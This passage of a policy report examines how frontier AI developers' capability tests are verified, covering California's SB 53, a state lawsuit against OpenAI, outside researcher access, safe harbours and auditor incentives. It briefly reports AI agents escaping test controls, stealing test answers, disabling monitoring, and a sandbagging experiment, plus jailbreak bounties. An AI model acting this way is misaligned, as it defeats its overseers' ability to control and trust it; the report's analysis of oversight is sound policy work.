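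A company that gives the European Commission incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request risks the same fine as one that refuses access to its model. The maximum is $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue.

### Employees who know about the other four runs

The state may be most likely to learn about all five runs from a staff member who saw them. SB 53 forbids a developer from punishing a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a danger or a violation. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would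 have dismissed them anyway.

SB 53 defines covered employees as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who runs hacking tests probably qualifies, but an engineer who only maintains the test harness may not. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed who was protected. Other employees can use California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct, and the Act expressly preserves that right.

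The larger gap for certification is in what an employee can report. An evaluator who knows that a published score is false can report a violation, but one who thinks the company gave a model poor tools may have nothing illegal to report, since SB 53 sets no standard for elicitation. That person would need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, which is hard to show about an ability that nobody has properly tested. The special protection also doesn't cover telling an outside evaluator such as METR.

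New York's amended Act has no whistleblower section. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes whistleblower protections in Illinois similar to California's. The EU's whistleblower rules protect a wider group, including contractors and job applicants who learned of a breach through their work.

### The first eleven months in California

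The first prominent accusation came within six weeks. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The group could make this accusation because OpenAI's commitments were public. But no court appears to have ruled on it, so readers have only the two sides' conflicting claims.

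The Hugging Face breach in July exposed a gap in incident-reporting rules. California concluded that the breach did not meet SB 53's threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours instead of 15 days.

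Under California's SB 53, developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. They must report other harm only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which California defines as narrowly as Illinois does. Deception by a model can be reportable without any harm, but only if it is aimed at the developer's controls, occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. So a model can escape during a capability test and ruin the test by stealing the answers, and the developer may have no duty under SB 53 to report it.

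The attorney general's office opened a formal investigation in August and continued to monitor the industry's compliance with California law. It served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, as the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on 16 November.

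The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state has not yet proved this. The case is the most important so far about a developer's description of its testing, but it does not rest mainly on SB 53, the statute California wrote for such cases. The front page of the complaint cites the state's older and broader laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state could still rely on SB 53 indirectly, because the unfair competition law also covers conduct that other statutes make illegal.

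According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesman said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the breach. But Bonta used some of the company's own publications against it, including its October report that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. This is a fair use of public evidence, but it may lead other developers to publish less, especially where the law requires only a summary.

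Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of late, missing or inadequate transparency reports since January. Reed and colleagues' scores for three developers' reports predate the law. From January 2027, California's emergency office must report each year on critical safety incidents, and the attorney general must report on whistleblowers' disclosures. Both reports will contain only anonymised totals, and neither has to include how many developers published their transparency reports on time or in enough detail.

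### Who does the verifying?

In November, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, examined how to put SB 53 into practice. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends the law's basic design. Governments risk making useless rules if they act too early and leaving people unprotected if they act too late. SB 53 lets the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, so that lawmakers can write better rules later.

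Ziosi and her co-authors also think California must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They treat the level of detail in frameworks as something the state has yet to decide. One of the writers works at the evaluator Transluce, which could gain from more demand for assessments, but the statute also shows the need, because it generates many documents without establishing a body of people to check the tests they describe.

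The report says the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves the state dependent on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The two descriptions can be reconciled. California can investigate a company once it suspects something, as the OpenAI subpoena shows, but SB 53 doesn't require anyone to check a company report that raises no suspicion, and a badly run test with a reassuring result is unlikely to raise any.

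### Cheap and open, but to how many?

The practical case for mandatory disclosure is strong. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A state can require disclosure before testing standards or licensed assessors exist. Most leading developers already published system cards, so the extra cost is low. Latham & Watkins told clients that Illinois would require no significant new spending for more than a year from a company already complying in California and New York.

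Publication also lets anyone object, including people no developer would hire. Academics, competitors and foreign government institutes can all read the same system card. No official chooses these readers, and no developer can dismiss them after a bad review. For example, Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro left out a comparison with human experts, which Reed and colleagues then supplied.

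In that case, the company misinterpreted its results, and the evidence was available to outsiders. Readers can also notice when a test covers too few areas or a conclusion goes beyond what the score supports, but they can't see discarded runs, faulty grading or a harness that never worked properly. Publishing more would help with some of this. A company could safely state its number of attempts, but not publish a list of questions about biological weapons or thousands of transcripts containing working attacks.

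Even with full disclosure, most people would depend on a few experts to judge the tests. Most readers could check the arithmetic in a report on a virology test, but few could tell whether the test's questions resemble the hard steps in making a biological weapon. If these experts work for developers or need access from them, they may prefer not to object in public. Disclosure laws also don't provide pay for reviewing the reports, so a lack of criticism in the month after a release may mean only that no qualified person had time to read the report.

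### What disclosure adds to an audit

Auditors can see discarded runs and confidential test questions, so audits fill some of the largest gaps in disclosure. Disclosure would still be useful once audits are routine, because Illinois will require an audit only once a year and a developer may release several models in that time. For most of the year, the transparency report will be the only public evidence about the newest model.

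Disclosure also gives the auditor something definite to check. If a company reports 300 attempts with 100 million tokens each, an auditor can count the attempts in the logs and look for any that weren't reported. An auditor can't usefully check a claim that the company "conducted rigorous testing", because almost any testing would fit it. Experts who read the figures may also notice problems that an auditor checking compliance might have no reason to mention, such as an outdated harness.

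The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from June, would require large developers both to publish transparency reports and to hire licensed assessors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. For three years, it would also block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, so states could not demand more detail than the federal government does. The forum expects the laws of California, New York and Illinois to be among the most affected.

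Audits could make it clearer what developers leave out of their disclosures. New York's office could adopt STREAM's condition that when a developer withholds hazardous details, a third party must confirm having seen them. The developer would publish the number of attempts, the budget and the number of runs it left out, and name the third party who had read the secret test questions. The third party would state separately whether those questions measured what the developer said they did.

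## Outside researchers with structured access

Outside experts who can run a model can test whether the reports required by disclosure laws are right. Academics and other independent experts try to reproduce a developer's results and publish what they find, so no single body certifies the developer's capability tests. People come to trust a result when attempts to refute it fail. This approach depends heavily on who gets access, which models they can test, and whether they can publish unfavorable findings.

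### Credits, invitations, bounties and enclaves

Anyone with a credit card can test most released models by paying for API access. Anthropic gives free credits to some researchers working on safety topics it considers high priority. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, the usual grant is $1,000. If one attempt at breaking into a simulated network costs $20, as in the earlier example, the grant pays for 50 attempts. If all 50 fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the model's success rate is still 5.8%. Repeating the 300 attempts behind the narrow certificate would cost $6,000. Scientists who use Claude for their own research can apply for up to $50,000 per project, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*.

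Anthropic picks the recipients once a month and may reject anyone for any reason. It sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week, so it doesn't explain refusals. Recipients get only the public models and must follow the ordinary usage policy, even if their research involves bypassing safeguards. A researcher who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an exemption. Others who study safeguards can apply to a bounty programme, but a critic with no contacts at the company has no obvious way to get an exemption to test dangerous abilities.

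Anthropic gives only a very limited number of testing partners access to its unreleased models. OpenAI vets a network of outside red-teamers and assigns them to projects as it chooses. Some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Five hours may be enough for a virologist to spot a dangerous answer, but not to repeat a developer's test.

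Bounties pay outsiders for finding specific faults. OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent. It excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. OpenAI handles biological jailbreaks in a private programme, for which it selects the participants and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. In July it doubled the programme's top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). In an earlier round, participants had to find one prompt that got the model to answer five biology questions without triggering moderation (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). A winning prompt would be evidence about the safeguards, but not about how well OpenAI had measured the model's knowledge.

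Secure enclaves could let outsiders test a secret model with secret questions, but so far they have supported only small trials with invited partners. The main routes compare as follows:

| Route | Who picks the researchers | Main restrictions | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free credits | The developer | Public models only; the usual terms of use apply | The researcher, though rules on reporting security flaws may delay publication |
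| Early access | The developer | Little time; confidential information stays secret | The tester, usually after the developer has checked the text |
| Private bounty | The developer | Only the set challenge | Depends on the non-disclosure agreement |
| Secure enclave | The developer and the outside partner, by agreement | Only code that both have approved | Both sides agree beforehand which results may leave the enclave |
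| Open-weight model | Nobody | The model's licence | The researcher |

A developer controls every route to its closed model except ordinary paid access, and it can still close a paying researcher's account. Researchers have the most freedom with open-weight models, but they can't use those to check a developer's test of a closed model.

Some outside work also depends on the developer for its direction. More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from it. The fellows study the company's priority questions with mentors it provides. They may produce excellent research and later become evaluators, but the fellowship isn't designed to independently check Anthropic's results.

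### A safe harbour for testers

A researcher without a helpful-only version of a model has to get around its refusals to find out whether they are hiding knowledge of biology, and the terms of service usually forbid this. The terms are most likely to deter honest testers, since criminals will ignore them.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney did so most often, and repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced copyrighted images. The researchers withheld details of most other cases to protect people's anonymity, and much of their evidence came from conversations with colleagues. They acknowledge that this evidence left out anyone who had been too worried to start such research.

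They propose that companies make two promises. The first is a legal safe harbour, under which a company would not sue good-faith researchers under US laws on computer hacking or on bypassing copyright protections, and would waive its terms of service for their research. In return, researchers would stay within the agreed systems, leave other people's data alone, report vulnerabilities promptly and keep the details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Protection would depend on how researchers behaved, not on their employer or qualifications. The company could not reserve the sole right to judge good faith, as Meta and Anthropic did at the time.

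A promise not to sue does little for a researcher who has lost their account. The second promise, a technical safe harbour, would therefore commit the company to making reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, running a transparent appeal process and restoring wrongly suspended accounts. Companies could also let universities or non-profits approve researchers. Each institution would have its own access keys and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers studying Meta's social media data. The developer would no longer choose individual researchers, though it could still choose only friendly institutions.

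These promises can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution, and they don't give researchers who may test the public model any right to see test logs or a version without safeguards.

### Reporting a flaw to everyone it affects

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the safe harbour in March 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper with 34 authors, added proposals for reporting flaws. Johnson explains in *Responsible AI Regulation* that researchers who find a flaw often don't report it, or tell only one developer when the same flaw affects several. The paper calls for shared infrastructure to pass reports on. It also recommends that system providers be required to offer safe harbours, and that governments buying AI favour systems that third parties have evaluated. Johnson is policy director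 at the Knight Institute, which has long campaigned for similar protections for researchers who study social media.

Shared reporting would be useful for capability tests too. OpenAI and Anthropic both use ExploitGym. If a researcher found that its grader rejected working attacks and told only OpenAI, Anthropic could keep publishing scores that were too low.

The computer security industry already has a public list of vulnerabilities, each with its own identifier. OpenAI can issue identifiers for security flaws that outsiders find in its products (OpenAI, 2025). A poor harness or a wrong answer key is a measurement fault that usually poses no threat to a computer system, so it fits poorly on a list of security flaws.

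### Who has adopted these protections

After seeing an early draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope remained unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, published its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* for any company to adopt (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees not to sue good-faith researchers, grants them limited exemptions from its terms and offers some help if someone else sues them. The statement covers most of the proposal's legal safe harbour but includes no right to appeal against a suspension.

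CyberScoop contrasted HackerOne's approach with the tighter control that OpenAI and Anthropic generally keep over outside research. Anthropic's disclosure policy tells researchers not to reveal a vulnerability to anyone else without notice from the company, which says it only wants to coordinate the timing. A delay is reasonable for a working attack, which criminals could copy, but there is much less reason to delay a paper arguing that a capability test had too few attempts.

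The EU's code of practice has the strongest provisions for outside researchers. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules. A developer's disclosure policy can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. But developers still judge the applications, and they need not offer this access for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. The special protections in California's and Illinois's frontier AI laws cover developers' employees, so an outside researcher who loses an account can't rely on them.

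### When a regulator picks the researchers

Researchers studying social media used to depend on access that companies could withdraw. X ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its CrowdTangle tool a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). In the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA) now gives researchers a legal right to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million EU users. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) describes two routes, one for public data and one for internal data such as moderation records. The internal data is more comparable to a developer's test logs.

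A researcher applies through an EU portal, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one in the country where the platform has its European base. The researcher's regulator can give an opinion, but the platform's regulator decides. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request for the data. The deciding regulator is often Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated when it published its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

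*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes its own team's experience of this process. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, for TikTok data to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days. It had failed on five of seven points, including security, independence from commercial interests and the case for needing the data. Although the team worked full time at universities, they had not proved that they were researchers, because their documents were in the wrong language. They blame themselves for much of this, and advise others to treat an application as a legal procedure that needs the university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

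Other applicants were also waiting. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The next day, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported a Commission official's statement that no researcher had yet obtained access. In mid-September, more than ten months after the portal opened, there had still been no approval for internal data, according to notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

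The public-data route has led to some enforcement, with the Commission fining X and accepting commitments from AliExpress. The record on internal data is poor, but the scheme is young, and regulators were still writing guidance when the first applications arrived.

The DSA now also covers part of a frontier developer's business. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the data-access duties will apply to ChatGPT's search function. A researcher might use these duties to request data on how ChatGPT selects news sources during an election, but would find it much harder to argue that they cover the logs of a hacking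 test on an unreleased model.

A similar right to study frontier models would keep developers from excluding their critics. But 80 working days is about 16 weeks, and a developer may replace a model soon after that. Regulators could save time by vetting a research team once, then letting it test each new model without another full application. They would also need enough staff in whichever country had most of the developers.

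### Three corrected results

Outsiders have already corrected some published results without a right to structured access. The case closest to certification is OpenAI's virology test of o3, where SecureBio's harder version showed an improvement over o1 that OpenAI's easier version had missed. SecureBio is a specialist with its own secret test questions, which most academics don't have.

Another correction concerned OpenAI's December 2024 announcement that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%. OpenAI's result came from 180 problems, and Epoch's from a later set of 290. If each set were a random sample of similar problems, the standard errors would be about 3.2 and 1.8 percentage points. The 15-point gap would then be about four times the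 combined standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have scored higher because it used a better harness or more computing power, or because the set of problems had changed. OpenAI had said it used a great deal of computing power to get its score. The score may well have been right for that setup, but customers could not expect it from the model they bought. Epoch wasn't a complete outsider, because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's development.

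In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models before releasing Llama 4, and that companies could choose which scores to publish. Even if all 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would be about two standard errors above the average by chance. With a standard error of 10 points, that would add about 20 points. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the analysis, and some of the researchers worked at Cohere, a rival developer. Still, the researchers could find the kind of discarded result that system cards leave out, because the leaderboard held records that Meta didn't control.

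All three corrections required details of how the original test was run. Developers often make results harder to compare by changing their methods. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, OpenAI reported scores for some models on only 477 of them. A model that solved 334 would score 70% on those 477, but 66.8% on the full set if it failed the other 23. Anthropic averaged one model's results over 5 trials, then averaged the next model's over 25 and also turned on its reasoning. An outsider who got a different score might have found an error or just used a different method.

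### How far replication can go

Variety is the main strength of this approach. Suppose 50 teams each have a 4% chance of finding a harness or prompt that brings out an ability the developer missed. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.96^50, or 87%. If they all use the same public harness, the chance may be little higher than 4%. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) also credits independent third parties with replication and freedom to experiment, but expects weaker quality control and less public accountability than with a government institute.

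One good refutation can be enough to overturn a developer's claim that its model lacks a dangerous ability. If a developer reports that its model can't break into a simulated network and a student gets the same model to do it ten times, the developer's conclusion is wrong, regardless of the student's reputation. Researchers don't charge the developer for this work and can argue in public about what the result means, so the developer can't end the argument by hiring someone else.

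These researchers usually can't influence a release, because most of them get to test a model only after it is on sale. The developer may also update the model while they are trying to replicate a result.

Fewer people can check a result when the subject is hazardous. Thurnherr and colleagues note that much of the work on biological tests needs no security clearance. But a researcher who finds that a model can give working instructions for a pathogen shouldn't publish the transcript, so other researchers can't examine the strongest evidence. Goanta and Iamnitchi foresee a similar difficulty with research on sensitive platform data and suggest new forms of peer review for it.

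Outside researchers also have no duty to reach a verdict. If five teams measure a model's success rate on a hacking test at 5%, 20%, 22%, 40% and 65%, each can defend its own figure, but none has to explain the differences or sign a statement about the developer's test. A certifier could use the five papers as evidence but would still have to see the developer's logs to learn why the company had reported 5%.

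Researchers choose what to study, so a new flagship model may attract dozens of teams while a cheaper version with weaker safeguards attracts none. Journals tend to prefer a refutation to a paper confirming that a developer was right. If nobody has refuted a result, readers can't tell whether 20 teams tried and failed or nobody tried. They could tell if teams listed each replication in a public register before starting it.

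## Who pays and chooses the certifier

Most outside researchers can publish an unwelcome result without losing income, because the developer doesn't employ them. But a certifier needs an appointment and a steady income, and the company whose tests it judges would provide both in Illinois, under the FRONTIER Act and under the White House accord.

### When leniency pays

Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's hacking tests are poor. It can report this or write something kinder. If it cares only about money, the kinder report pays when:

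r × V > p × L

V is the total fees the auditor expects from this client in future, and r is how much an honest but unfavorable report raises the chance of losing the client. p is the chance that someone discovers the leniency, and L is the penalty, including fines and lost business.

Say the fee is $2 million a year and the auditor hopes to keep the client for five more years, so V is $10 million. An honest report makes dismissal 30 percentage points more likely, which costs the auditor $3 million on average. The chance of discovery is 5% and the penalty is $20 million, for an expected cost of $1 million. The auditor is therefore $2 million better off if it is lenient. Different reforms change different parts of this sum:

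| Reform | What changes | Expected cost of honesty | Expected cost of leniency | Does leniency pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $3 million | $1 million | Yes |
| A central pool pays, but the developer still chooses | Nothing | $3 million | $1 million | Yes |
| A regulator assigns the auditor, and the developer can't dismiss it | r falls to zero | $0 | $1 million | No |
| No auditor may serve more than three years | V falls to $4 million in the first year | $1.2 million | $1 million | Barely |
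| Someone repeats a random share of the work | p rises to 20% | $3 million | $4 million | No |
| Courts or regulators punish more heavily | L rises to $80 million | $3 million | $4 million | No |

Who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays. Paying auditors from a central pool achieves nothing by itself, because the developer can still replace a strict auditor.

This estimate probably understates the pressure on an AI auditor, because there are only about five large frontier developers and all of them would hear about a harsh report. If each of the other four became 10 percentage points less likely to offer the auditor a similar contract, an honest but harsh report would cost the auditor an expected $4 million more. But some clients will pay more for an auditor that others trust.

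Even an auditor that doesn't fear dismissal could test very little and still be paid if its fee is guaranteed and nobody inspects its work.

### The Gujarat trial

Economists tested several of these reforms together in a two-year trial with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the trial.

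Since 1996, many of the state's most polluting plants have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the plant and the regulator. The rules already required auditors to renew their certification every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike them off for a false report.

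These safeguards failed. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably inventing readings.

The trial covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
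- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard. The new system cut these false readings by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants in the new system, so the improvement came from the rules and not from better auditors.

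The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants polluted less. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, mainly for extreme violations. The size of the fall is less certain than the change in reporting, because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the fall to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

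The trial can't show how much each part contributed, because the researchers introduced the first three together. But reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues also argue that each part depends on the others. A plant that can still choose its auditor will find a lenient one even if a pool pays the fee, and an auditor who is paid more but not checked may keep the extra money without doing a better audit.

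### From 473 plants to five developers

Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure pollution but had an incentive not to do it honestly. AI assessors may be honest and still fail to find a hidden ability, as the team in the AI Security Institute's sandbagging experiment did. Better incentives would encourage assessors to try harder and report what they found, but would not give them an effective way to find hidden abilities.

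Back-checks worked in Gujarat because a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet. A second AI assessor could rerun a test on a frozen version of a model, which would expose invented results and might expose selectively reported ones. An exact repeat would also reproduce any problems caused by a poor test harness, so the back-checker should run some of the tests with its own harness.

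The number of clients also matters. Checking 20% of five annual audits means checking an average of one a year. If inspectors picked each audit independently, an auditor with two of the five clients would have only a 36% chance of being checked in a given year. Checking part of every audit would be better. If each audit covered 40 tests, inspectors could repeat eight of them at every developer.

Random assignment would also leave less to chance in AI, because only a few organisations could assess a frontier developer's biology tests, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an AI auditor would.

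Finally, plants cleaned up because a regulator acted on the reports. An honest report under the White House accord may change much less, because the accord has no penalties.

### Financial auditors after Enron

The American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. Andersen risked losing both fees if it upset Enron, and its consulting meant it was auditing work it had helped to design. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Andersen stopped auditing listed companies.

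Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act restricted the other services that auditors can sell to companies they audit, and it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a US financial regulator, wanted the law to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't agree. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

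The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others every three years. It counts an audit as seriously deficient if the auditor didn't gather enough evidence to support its opinion. At the "Big Four" firms, the rate of serious deficiencies rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. In 2025 it was 8%, as Ho and Flook (2026) reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%. The PCAOB put the rate for all the firms it inspected at 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024.

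Inspectors choose most of the audits they review because those audits look risky, so the typical audit is probably better than these rates suggest. A deficient audit can also reach the right conclusion. Still, the figures show that auditors were signing some opinions without enough evidence even after about two decades of inspections and detailed standards. They can't show how much the Act improved auditing, because no public inspector produced comparable figures before it.

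The sudden improvement in 2025 may be due as much to changes at the inspector as to changes at the firms. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) points out that the SEC had cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced all but one of its board members. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year, and the post estimates the probability of such a fall by chance at 1 in 6,000. If the earlier trend had continued, the Big Four's rate would have been 14–17%.

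EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The post describes its suspicion as speculative, and its calculation rules out luck but not a change in which audits the inspectors picked. Outsiders can't settle the question because firms may challenge draft findings before publication and the law keeps those challenges secret. An inspector of AI auditors could reduce this doubt by publishing how many findings it dropped or softened after a challenge, without giving details.

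An inspector of AI auditors would also have far fewer audits to compare. The PCAOB examined 64 audits at each Big Four firm in 2025, but an AI auditor might have only two clients. If one of its two audits were deficient, its deficiency rate would be 50%, which would be almost no evidence of its usual quality.

Financial auditing has a rule of thumb for when an auditor depends too much on one client, usually 10% or 15% of its annual fees. An AI assessor with five clients paying equal fees would get 20% from each, and would need at least seven to fall below 15% and at least eleven to fall below 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditing may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work.

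A large accounting firm would easily stay below either limit, but it might hope to sell the same developer consulting worth far more than the audit. Arthur Andersen sold consulting to Enron while auditing it.

### Boeing's delegated certification

For years, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let aircraft manufacturers certify a growing share of their own work. Boeing eventually certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX itself. Some of its employees represented the FAA while on Boeing's payroll. According to Brundage and colleagues, internal surveys found that 39% felt undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported a safety concern. Managers often overruled technical experts who objected. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and in 2020 Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems.

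Commercial aviation achieved an exceptional safety record while the FAA was delegating more and more work, so the 96% figure isn't damning in itself. The more worrying finding is that people meant to represent the regulator depended on Boeing for their careers.

Frontier developers' own testing staff are in much the same position, except that they don't formally represent a regulator. The METR evaluators inside Anthropic are better protected because METR employs them, but Anthropic can still end their access. The FAA also had detailed technical rules and the power to ground an aircraft, and American officials have no equivalent of either for capability tests.

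### Fees, free credits and donations

AI assessors disagree about whether to charge developers. METR takes no payment from developers and relies mainly on donations, though it refuses them from employees of frontier AI companies. It calls the free tokens it gets from developers "significant" but gives no amount on its public funding page.

That last rule appears to be fairly new. In an undated fundraising post, METR's Beth Barnes wrote that METR was open to such donations if they came from people below the senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. She said METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave free model access as an example.

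Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market rate. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, at least until the field develops something better. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result and doesn't accept separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it.

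METR's approach removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a developer can still withdraw things other than fees. If an evaluator used free tokens worth $3 million a year, losing them could hurt as much as losing a $3 million contract. Losing access to the next model could hurt even more, because the evaluator would have nothing to test. Apollo's approach makes the payment easier to see and lets its income grow as more developers want evaluations. Both organisations would be easier to judge if they published the yearly value of everything they received from each developer, including tokens.

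AVERI accepts API credits from frontier developers but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). It doesn't plan to audit anyone itself, so its conflicts of interest would affect the standards it proposes rather than the verdict of a particular audit.

However, AVERI takes money from some of those developers' current and former employees, though not from executives, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Brundage, who worked at OpenAI for seven years, says these donors know the companies' secrets and want more accountability. That is plausible, but employees often own shares whose value could fall after an unfavorable audit. If AVERI published the total donated by each company's current and former staff, readers could judge how much this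 conflict of interest matters.

The AI Underwriting Company, another of AVERI's donors, has a direct interest in demand for audits. It is a specialised insurer that writes standards auditors could check companies against. Two people from the company also helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*.

Donors and assessors may also have a financial stake in the companies being assessed. METR and AVERI name many of their donors, but the lists don't show who holds shares in a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues would ban lead auditors from owning such shares directly and make everyone else on the audit disclose theirs. Former employees of private companies can find it hard to sell their shares quickly, so a strict ban would exclude some of the people who know most about how developers test. Auditors who have never worked in AI may still own part of Google through an index fund.

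### People who change employers

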